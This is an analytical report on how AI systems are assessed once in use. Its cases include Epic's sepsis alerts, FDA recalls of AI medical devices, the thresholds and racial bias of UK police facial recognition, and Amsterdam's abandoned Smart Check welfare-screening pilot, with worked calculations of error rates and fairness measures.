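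This again gives the assessment a threshold, but one that limits what the model can do, whereas a hospital needs a limit on how often patients come to harm. Such a report might give the hospital good reason to think that the model won't help terrorists, but it wouldn't show how often the model misses a heart attack. The developer also chooses the acceptable level itself, as providers do under Article 9 of the AI Act, although the AI Office can question the choice.

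In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, most of them from independent researchers. They looked for seven topics: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who prepare data or moderate content.

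Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and had declined in areas such as bias and environmental impact. Independent evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. But they couldn't replace developers' reporting, because only developers can give authoritative information about where their data came from, what training cost or how they treated content moderators. In interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped to sell the product or a rule required them.

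The comparison somewhat favours the independent evaluators. Reuel and colleagues found the independent studies by searching for work on these seven topics, so nearly all of them would cover at least one, but they included developers' reports regardless of topic. They also left out joint evaluations with bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, because those focus on areas like biosecurity. A developer that focused mainly on weapons risks could therefore score badly here while taking safety seriously. These selection choices do not explain the decline over time, however, because the researchers judged developers' older and newer reports by the same scheme.

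Because evaluation is split between developers and independent researchers, a hospital would have to gather results from many papers, some of which may have tested an older version of the model. Reuel and colleagues propose shared infrastructure to collect independent evaluations in one place, which would save time. But their study covers only properties that researchers can test without knowing the application, so the hospital would still have to run the model on its own triage notes and count the mistakes.

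### Does publication create pressure to improve?

Defenders of publication rules can reply that even a thin document gives outsiders something to criticise, and that criticism improves the documents and makes systems safer. New York offers some support. Because employers had to post their audits, researchers could find the random test data and the identical results. The city then checked 32 companies from the researchers' lists of published audits, and the Comptroller's criticism of that check led the city to promise changes. Probably none of this would have happened if the audits had been confidential.

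So far, the pressure has mostly produced promises about enforcement. It is much harder to tell whether the hiring tools got better. Gerchick and colleagues found reports from both 2023 and 2024 for only 13 of the 25 reports they had from the first year. Some newer reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones. Few gave enough information to tell whether the tool had changed, so a higher impact ratio could reflect a fairer tool or just a different set of applicants. Some employers and auditors also replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, which makes progress hard to track.

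Having to publish audits can also give companies a reason to hide results. The maximum fine under Local Law 144 is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuous violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit with a low impact ratio could help the person suing. A lawyer might reasonably tell a client that posting a bad audit is riskier than posting none, especially if the city rarely checks.

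A December 2025 change in New York State law may have strengthened both kinds of pressure. The state's human rights law now expressly recognises claims based on a practice's discriminatory effect, even without intent to discriminate. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out that an employer takes a risk if it keeps using a tool after data show such an effect, or if it never checks for one. An employer persuaded by this would audit its tool and fix any problems, but might still prefer to keep the first results private.

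Lawmakers could change these incentives. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the enforcement agency before they use a tool. The agency would publish all the audits in one place and keep the old ones available. Employers could no longer quietly replace a bad audit, and the agency would know when an audit was overdue. This would not help with employers that wrongly decide the law doesn't cover them, so lawmakers would also need to define what the law covers in a way that depends less on how each employer describes its hiring process.

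Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell people about automated hiring tools but does not require bias audits, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Courts and officials may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they evaluate a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test their tools properly, but applicants may never see the results unless someone sues.

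Publication probably works best when the reader has some power over the organisation, and most job seekers don't. They would have to find the audit, understand it and be able to afford to turn down the job. Trained students often couldn't even find an audit in half an hour. Large customers have more power. A hospital group, for example, could refuse to buy a triage tool until the supplier published its error rates for patients who need an interpreter. The developers who spoke to Reuel and colleagues suggested that they respond to demands like this.

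## Tests of systems in use

The error rates a supplier reports are useful to a hospital only if they hold on its own wards. Researchers and a government laboratory have tested several systems that hospitals and police forces already use, often with results a buyer might not have expected.

### An alarm for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment can save lives. Many US hospitals use electronic records from Epic, which also supplies a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from data such as laboratory results and medication. Staff get an alert when the risk score passes a threshold.

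In 2021, Wong and colleagues reported that the first version performed much worse in a hospital than Epic had reported. At the standard alert setting, it flagged only 33 per cent of the admitted patients who had sepsis, and only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. At those rates, a hospital with 100 sepsis patients would get alerts about 275 people. Staff would check 242 patients who did not have sepsis, and the model would miss 67 of the 100 who did. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study of two emergency departments in Houston, cites Wong and colleagues' results as a reason to test the model in more hospitals.

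Epic has since updated the model, and the evidence has improved. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems. The area under the curve (AUC) was between 0.82 and 0.92. This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But results varied considerably between institutions, and the model produced many alerts, most of which were still wrong. The study recommends that each hospital test the model locally and find ways to silence some alerts.

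The AUC also depends on what researchers count, because the model keeps updating its score during a patient's stay. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, version 2 had an AUC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counted once, but only 0.62 when each prediction counted separately. The share of correct alerts fell from 14.5 per cent to about 4 per cent, which means roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. If a nurse needs five minutes to check an alert, finding each true one takes about two hours. Both AUCs are accurate, but a hospital that saw only the 0.86 would probably underestimate the workload.

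Version 2 seems better at telling patients apart than version 1, although the studies used different hospitals and alert settings. These figures don't measure whether the alerts save lives. That also depends on how staff respond, and a nurse who has checked 24 false alerts may well be slower to check the next alert.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

A model's alerts can become much less reliable even if the model works exactly as it did in testing. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of patients who have a disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90 per cent of those who don't (its specificity). The developer tests it on 1,000 records, half from patients with the disease. A hospital then uses it on 1,000 patients, 7 per cent of whom have the disease.

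| | Developer's test | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 500 | 70 |
| Correct flags | 450 | 63 |
| Wrong flags | 50 | 93 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 90 per cent | 40 per cent |

The hospital has far more healthy patients than the test did, so the same 10 per cent error rate produces more wrong flags. An assessor who sees "90 per cent accurate" in a brochure should ask how common the disease was among the test patients and recalculate with the hospital's own figure.

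Sensitivity and specificity can change too. *Transforming sepsis management* lists differences between hospitals in patients, medical practice and data quality as reasons models do worse outside research settings. The definition of sepsis also affects the measured results. If a hospital orders blood tests a few hours later than the hospital where the developer tested the model, the model has less information when its prediction is needed. The model can also look better than it is. If it uses medication data and a doctor has already prescribed antibiotics for suspected sepsis, a high score may count as a correct prediction but give the doctor no new information.

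### Recalls of medical devices

Recalls are a broader but cruder measure of what goes wrong after a device reaches the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, covered 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, or 6 per cent, had a total of 182 recall events. According to MedTech Dive, the most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A US health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

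Early recalls suggest that many problems were present at launch, when a better assessment might have found them. But the 43 per cent figure is partly due to many of the devices being new, since a device authorised in mid-2024 could only have had an early recall by the time of the study.

Tinglong Dai, the study's lead author, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials. The FDA's usual route for authorising AI devices, called 510(k), helps explain this. The manufacturer has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For a new type of device, the FDA asks whether the probable benefits to health outweigh the probable risks, and a 510(k) review mostly relies on an earlier judgement of that kind. This saves time when the two devices are similar, but it works less well for AI, because two products with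 the same purpose can learn different things from different data.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026) covers 903 devices and also reports that those with missing information on clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. Recalls also seemed more common among devices that were used incorrectly. Their estimated recall rate was 3.33 times that of other devices, but the plausible range was 0.97 to 10.71, so the true difference could be very large or close to zero.

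These studies don't prove that clinical testing prevents recalls. Manufacturers that run trials may also write better software or choose safer products. Recalls also depend on someone noticing a fault, so a device that is slightly wrong about many patients may never be recalled. Someone is more likely to notice a fault if thousands of hospitals use the device. TechTarget reports that most recalls involved publicly traded companies, and it would be useful to know how much more widely hospitals use those companies' products.

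Manufacturers can also change a model after authorisation, which could make the original evidence out of date. Under non-binding guidance that the FDA finalised at the end of 2024, a manufacturer can describe planned changes, and how it will test them, in its original application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. This should get improvements to patients faster, but a hospital that tested the old version would still need to test the new one.

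### How a face-matching threshold works

British police can use facial recognition software to search about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. An officer submits an image of an unknown person, perhaps from CCTV, and the software returns photos whose similarity score exceeds a threshold. Setting the threshold too high causes the software to miss people who are in the database, while setting it too low returns more people who merely look similar.

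In December 2025, the UK government published *Facial Recognition Technologies*, a test of this software by the National Physical Laboratory, the country's national measurement institute. The laboratory searched about 180,000 custody photos for 401 volunteers. The volunteer's photo was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for 3,914. The table shows how often the software missed a person who was in the database, and how often it returned at least one wrong person when the right one was absent.

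| Threshold | Missed matches | False matches, all volunteers | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false-match rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women, 0.4 per cent for Black men and 0.1 per cent for white women. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed all the false matches, but the software then missed 13 per cent of Black volunteers, 9 per cent of white volunteers and 2 per cent of Asian volunteers. On these photos, 0.85 looks like a good compromise. At 0.85 rather than 0.80, the police would lose 1.6 per cent of true matches and avoid more than 90 per cent of false ones.

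A false match mainly affects people in the database who resemble the person the police are looking for. The software usually returns people of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the submitted image. So when officers search for an unknown Black woman, other Black women are the most likely to become suspects by mistake.

The test was easier than police work in at least two ways. The volunteers' photos were mostly sharp, but CCTV images can be poor, which could lower the scores of true matches. The real database is also about 100 times larger, so it contains many more people who might look like the suspect. So the right threshold for real searches could be quite different from 0.85.

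### How the police chose their threshold

Police chiefs learned of the disparities in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the *Guardian*, reports from internal documents that the National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the change after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey date the reversal to the following month, while Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* puts both decisions in November 2024.

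According to the council's documents, the higher threshold reduced bias by race, age and sex but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. At about 25,000 searches a month, roughly 3,500 would return a potential match instead of 14,000.

But the number of leads is a poor measure of benefit, because it includes false ones. If real searches had behaved like the laboratory's test, the software would still have found about 92 per cent of the people who were in the database, even at the strictest threshold in the table. So if only 14 per cent of searches returned anyone, at most about 15 per cent could have had a true match, and most of the leads that forces lost would have been false.

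The forces could reply that their images are much worse than the test photos, so the higher threshold also removed many true matches. This is plausible. They could have settled the question by following up a sample of searches at both thresholds and counting how many leads were correct. No such check appears in the available accounts of the decision.

The Home Office has other evidence of benefits, though it is fairly thin. Its *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications took about 14 days without the software and typically minutes with it. That saves a lot of time if the identification is right. In London, the Metropolitan Police identified 10,431 people from images of unknown suspects in the year to March 2025, 2,126 of them with software, according to New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026). Biometric Update reports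 that in 2026 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, found that forces generally couldn't show that searching custody photos with this technology had clearly improved their performance.

The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. However, the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test states that, at the police's setting, the software finds over 99 per cent of people in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where Black and Asian volunteers had far more false matches than white volunteers. The Home Office describes false matches only as more likely for some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

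The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law, also had little chance to object, because it learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), it called this disappointing given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

In this decision, the police made a trade-off without a stated limit on acceptable risk. They had measured the disparity and knew of a setting that reduced it, but they had no rule for how many extra false matches to accept for each true one, and no estimate of how many true matches they were getting.

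### Whether officers catch the false matches

The Home Office's main defence is that a false match is only a lead. A trained operator compares the faces, then an investigator checks them again and looks for other evidence. If both do this well, a false match may waste some police time without ever affecting the person in the photo.

The inspectorate found that this safeguard worked unevenly. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* reports that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* adds that inspectors found a few cases in which officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action. In a Home Office survey of 779 database users, about a third either wrongly believed that a match meets the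 legal requirement for identification evidence or were unsure. Only 13 per cent of eligible users responded, so the figure for all users could be higher or lower.

Forces are supposed to audit 1 per cent of these searches. Of the 43 forces in England and Wales, 2 had audited the required number and 10 had audited more. Another 22 submitted incomplete information or none, 7 had no auditor, and in 2 the auditor couldn't access the database. So for most forces, nobody could use the audits to find out how well officers catch false matches.

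It is also unclear how many people the bias has harmed. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to Wilding and Boffey. The inspectorate later could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any. But mistaken arrests do happen with such software. Police arrested a 26-year-old man at home in Southampton after Thames Valley Police's software matched him to footage of a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he said he had never visited, according to New Statesman. One case can't show how common this is, or whether a different threshold would have prevented it.

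### Matching faces in the street

Live face matching compares passers-by with a watchlist of people the police want to find. Almost no one who walks past is on the list, so the base rate is much lower than in a hospital, and the false-alert rate has to be tiny.

In 2024–25, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 facial recognition alerts were correct and led to 962 arrests, according to the UK Parliament's research office, POST. It puts the false-positive rate at 0.0003 per cent, which implies that the cameras scanned about 3.3 million faces. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards, suggests a limit of 1 false alert per 1,000 people in most situations. The same cameras could have met that limit with about 3,300 false alerts, in which case fewer than 40 per cent of all their alerts would have been correct.

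These results show that a system can work well in use, at least by this measure. They don't include the wanted people whom the cameras missed. They also depend on the threshold, which was 0.6. Computer Weekly reports that in an earlier laboratory test of software made by NEC, false matches began to show a statistically significant racial imbalance at 0.58. The laboratory recommends 0.64, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. A force that lowers the threshold slightly to catch more suspects could therefore lose much of its safety margin.

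The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) shows how much the verdict can depend on other settings. The laboratory ran Corsight's software on recorded videos of volunteers walking past cameras in London and Cardiff. The software's thresholds use a different scale from those above. The laboratory treated a difference between groups as a problem if it was statistically significant and the worst-affected group exceeded the limit of 1 in 1,000.

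| Threshold | Watchlist | Estimated false alerts for Black women | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18,000 people | 1 in 375 | Not equitable |
| 50 | 1,800 people | 1 in 3,700 | Equitable |
| 55 | 18,000 people | 1 in 1,200 | Equitable |

A smaller watchlist lowers everyone's chance of a false match, so the system can pass even though Black women still get more false alerts than other groups. Passing it is defensible if the remaining risk is very small. But a force that passed with 1,800 faces and later expanded its watchlist to 18,000 would need a new assessment, even if it changed nothing else.

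The pass at threshold 55 is also uncertain. The laboratory ran this test with 180,000 faces and scaled the results down. There were only seven false alerts, which involved three volunteers: an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. With so few cases, the test could easily have missed a real difference between groups. The estimated rate for Black women, 1 in 1,200, has a standard error as large as the estimate, so the true rate could well be above the limit.

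At threshold 55, the software recognised 84 per cent of the volunteers on the watchlist on one day in Oxford Street and 93 per cent on another day at Piccadilly Circus. Part of this gap may be due to differences between each day's volunteers. Still, a force that tested its cameras in only one place could get a misleading figure for another.

Some police forces act on such risks. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms that Essex Police paused live face matching after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. The force paused before the regulator's audit, so it did not need an order to stop.

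### When the software changes

An assessment applies to one version of a system. The national database's face-matching software got a new algorithm in 2021. Wilding and Boffey report that Home Office tests the next year showed seven times as many correct matches, but also more false matches for women than for men and differences between racial groups. Although the update was an improvement overall, it still needed new checks for each group.

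Failing to update can also be a problem. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the police were using version 5.5 of the software, from 2020, although the supplier had already reached version 5.9. Better software had become available, even though the old version was no less accurate than before. A risk that was hard to avoid in 2020 may no longer be acceptable once an update would reduce it.

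The government has chosen replacement software from Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new software found every volunteer who was in the database and returned nobody for those who were not, within a certain range of thresholds. The laboratory used the same volunteers and mostly the same photos as in the test of the old software, so the comparison is fair.

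The new software is still biased at some settings. At a much higher threshold, it missed 7.5 per cent of Black volunteers, 4.8 per cent of white volunteers and 2.6 per cent of Asian volunteers. With blurred CCTV images and 19 million photos, the range of thresholds that gives no errors may shrink or disappear, and the police would again have to choose between missed and false matches. They should test the software on real searches before they settle on a threshold.

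The replacement is now due in 2027, a year later than the Home Office had expected. The government also plans a law that would require police forces to show independent evidence that their software does not discriminate, and an oversight body that could pause use of the software (Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*). The law would protect people better if the evidence had to come from tests run at the threshold and database size that each force uses.

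### Selection and blame

The systems in these tests are not a random sample. Researchers tend to study products that many people use, that have caused concern or that are accessible. Hospitals and police forces may also be more willing to let researchers test their systems if they expect good results. These biases work in different directions, so nobody can use these cases to estimate what share of AI systems perform worse in use than their assessments suggested.

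A failed test also doesn't show that a bad assessment caused the failure. Epic's model could have passed a careful assessment in one hospital and still failed in another with different patients. The police had good measurements before they returned to the lower threshold, so a more thorough test might not have changed their decision. The role of assessment is easier to judge for Amsterdam's welfare software, whose results got worse in a live pilot, because the city documented its choices from the design stage on.

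## One case in full: Amsterdam's welfare screening system

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, its software for screening welfare applications, in 2019. The city stopped the project in November 2023 after a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the city's code and documents, ran its own tests on the model and had the city run more on real applicants' data. Lighthouse reported the story with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), available from the Pulitzer Center.

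### What the city wanted

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. Payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city.

The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. The software was supposed to flag fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those it flagged, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The city projected that the software would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, since applicants who are overpaid have to repay the excess. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer and More Efficient* (2025) describes preventing such debts as the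 main aim, ahead of catching as many fraudsters as possible.

Dutch officials had good reason to be careful after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The accusations put families in debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. DutchNews.nl (2024) and Amnesty International (2023) partly blame an algorithm, although Lighthouse Reports considers the extent of its role unclear. Amsterdam itself had used a cruder tool, the Fraud Scorecard, which treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

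### The model and its reviewers

The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, such as previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up separate contributions from its features, so staff can see why an application got a high score. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

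An explainable model can still learn from bad data. Smart Check predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy". That label came from earlier staff decisions, and the city admitted it was open to interpretation. The city consulted Sennay Ghebreab's lab at the University of Amsterdam, and he warned that the model could inherit historic biases from such data. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

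The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also assessed its effects on privacy and human rights. The City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the project's entry in the public algorithm register, describes human safeguards. One employee would check whether a flag was justified, a second would investigate, and a third would decide on the application. Staff would also get training on over-reliance on the system.

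The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 members including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, disagreed. The city first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021, and in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It objected to the use of age as a risk factor and the lack of democratic control, and argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. That figure is plausible. If caseworkers flag 7 per cent of applicants and more than half of the investigations find nothing, they confirm a problem in at most 3.5 per cent of applications.

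The city removed age and some other variables, then continued. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), the city's own account, presents this as a success for public participation. But the changes only addressed the objection to particular variables. They did not address the council's view that it is wrong to score everyone in order to find 3 per cent, which is a judgement about acceptable risk.

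### How the first model treated two groups

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the first model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

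Lighthouse's figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show how much the result depends on the measure:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged applicants, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
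| False positive rate (FPR) | Wrong flags, as a share of applicants who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Three measures suggest that the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, but the false discovery rate suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more often wrong.

The measures disagree partly because the two groups had different shares of applications labelled worth investigating, which can be calculated from the table. Out of 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model wrongly flagged 137, or 25.86 per cent of those who did not need investigating. So about 530 (137 / 0.2586) did not need investigating, and the other 470 or so, about 47 per cent, were labelled worth investigating. The same calculation for non-Dutch applicants gives about 403 (177 / 0.4388) who did not need investigating, so about 60 per cent were labelled worth investigating.

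Both shares are far above the 7 per cent whom caseworkers normally flagged. Lighthouse does not say which of the city's datasets the figures come from, so they are more useful for understanding the measures than for estimating how many Amsterdam applicants make mistakes.

The city decided to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. It thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022), published the same month as the first test, contains a decision tree for making such choices.

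This measure has a weakness, though, because it divides by all applicants, including those who do need investigating. Suppose the false positive share were exactly 14 per cent in both groups. Out of 1,000 applicants in each, the model would wrongly flag 140. That is 26 per cent of the 530 Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, but 35 per cent of the 403 such non-Dutch applicants. The model would pass the city's test, but an honest non-Dutch applicant would still be more likely to be flagged than an honest Dutch one.

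### Why the measures can't all be equal

A formula connects the measures. Let p be the share of a group that is worth investigating, and let the true positive rate (TPR) be the share of those people whom the model flags. Then:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × TPR

For 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, p is 0.597, so 597 are worth investigating. The model flags 354 of them, which makes the TPR 59 per cent. One flag in three is wrong, so there are 177 wrong flags alongside the 354 correct ones. Dividing 177 by the 403 people who did not need investigating gives an FPR of 44 per cent.

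Suppose the model had the same TPR of 50 per cent and the same FDR of 36 per cent for both groups. The last two parts of the formula would be identical, but p / (1 − p) is 0.89 for Dutch applicants and 1.48 for non-Dutch applicants. The FPR would therefore be 25 per cent for Dutch applicants and 42 per cent for non-Dutch applicants. When the groups have different values of p, a model that wrongly flags anyone can't have the same FPR, FDR and TPR for both.

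The formula only rules out making all the gaps zero at once, so a more accurate model could still reduce all of them. The formula therefore doesn't support Lighthouse's comparison of the problem to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. For example, a more accurate model might find 80 per cent of the applications worth investigating in each group, with only 10 per cent of its flags wrong. Its FPR would be 8 per cent for Dutch applicants and 13 per cent for non-Dutch applicants. Compared with the first model, the FPR gap would fall from 18 percentage points to 5, the FDR gap from 6 to 0, and the gap in the share of people flagged from 18 to 11.

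All these calculations assume that the labels are correct. If 34 of the 354 flags of non-Dutch applicants that staff judged justified were in fact unjustified, and staff made no such mistakes about Dutch applicants, the false discovery rate would be higher for non-Dutch applicants after all.

### Reweighting the data

The city tried to remove the bias against migrants by giving some past cases more weight in training than others. Suppose the data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of them labelled as worth investigating, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them labelled. The developers could multiply the weight of the 40 labelled Western cases by 1.25 and reduce the weight of the other 60, so that each set counts as 50. They would do the reverse for the non-Western cases. Both groups would then appear to need investigating equally often, and the model would be less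 likely to treat features linked to nationality as warning signs.

In the city's tests, reweighting removed most of the difference between Western and non-Western applicants. The model also seemed about 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the team could continue "because it was fair".

But the developers had corrected only for nationality. The bias against men remained, and Lighthouse found that the gap between full-time parents and people without children had grown. The city had not included parental status in its bias analysis. The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew substantially.

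Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights researcher who advised the city, pointed out that a model can be fair to migrants on average and still be unfair to some of them. If it wrongly flagged 18 of 100 migrant women and 10 of 100 migrant men, the average of 14 per cent could match the rate for everyone else. The city could test migrant women separately, but it would then have to consider migrant women in certain postcodes, and so on. The results would become less reliable as the groups got smaller.

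### The live pilot

The city says the pilot ran from April to August 2023, while Lighthouse says it ran from June to August. The pilot may have begun with a limited set of applications that a caseworker also reviewed, before the model screened all new applications from June, which could explain the difference. Unlike the earlier tests, the pilot could lead to real investigations.

Before the pilot, the register listed three advantages of the new approach. Lighthouse's analysis of the results supports none of them:

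| Claim in the register | Result in the pilot |
|---|---|
| The model treats groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. | It was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch than non-Dutch applicants. |
| It is better than staff at recognising which applications need investigating. | The share of investigations that found a problem barely changed. |
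| It leads to fewer unnecessary investigations. | There were more investigations. |

The extra investigations are the easiest result to explain. More than half of the people in the model's training cases had the label, so it probably scored ordinary applicants too high. Lighthouse suggests the city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The first model had been more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch applicants, while the corrected model was more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. Perhaps the correction suited the older data but went too far for the people who applied in summer 2023. Investigators may also have been more willing to confirm suspicions about non-Dutch applicants, which would make flags of Dutch applicants look wrong more often.

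Chance could have contributed too. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, it would have wrongly flagged 22 per cent more women than men. A model equally likely to wrongly flag either sex would still produce a gap at least this large nearly one time in five. The real number of wrong flags may have been higher, which would make chance a less likely explanation.

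The city's account, on Openresearch.amsterdam, is more positive about the pilot. It reports that the model appeared to work better than the old method, that false positives decreased, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. An inconclusive bias analysis is reasonable for such a small pilot. The claim about false positives is harder to accept, because more investigations with the same success rate would mean more wrongful ones. The city may have counted differently, for example by leaving out flags that the first employee rejected. Lighthouse's account seems more reliable here because it includes published data, while the city's summary has no figures.

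Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records with Lighthouse, so the journalists had to trust the city's totals. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, although the differences did not change the main findings.

### The decision to stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. The council formally agreed to end the project on 17 April 2024. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the project to autumn 2024, "nearly a year" after the reporting began. This is probably a typing error for 2023, because Lighthouse requested the documents in January 2023 and its methodology gives the date as November 2023.

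The city made this decision because it could not rule out discrimination with certainty. No statistical test can provide certainty, and the caseworkers would have failed the same standard. The city also had no agreed view of how much certainty was enough. In *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, a letter to Amsterdam's audit office dated 10 October 2023, the city executive accepted a recommendation to discuss this question with the council and planned to present proposals in the first half of 2024. The letter concerns the city's algorithms in general and does not mention Smart Check. The alderman had to decide about Smart Check before that discussion took place.

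A stated limit could have changed the decision. For example, if the city had applied a rule to its own measure that no group's rate may exceed the city-wide rate by more than a quarter, a 22 per cent gap between women and men would have passed. Under a stricter limit of 10 per cent between any two groups, the model would have failed, and the caseworkers probably would have too.

Politics also influenced the decision to stop. De Zwart had recommended ending the project in early November, arguing that the city had not shown enough need for the algorithm to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Team members wanted about another year to improve the algorithm. Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The measurements gave him a reason to stop, but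 fear of another scandal may have made him less willing to allow more time.

### A different outcome in Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. The city investigated those with the highest scores, an average of 1,000 people a year. The model used 315 variables, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' personal impressions. It was only 50 per cent better at finding fraud than random selection.

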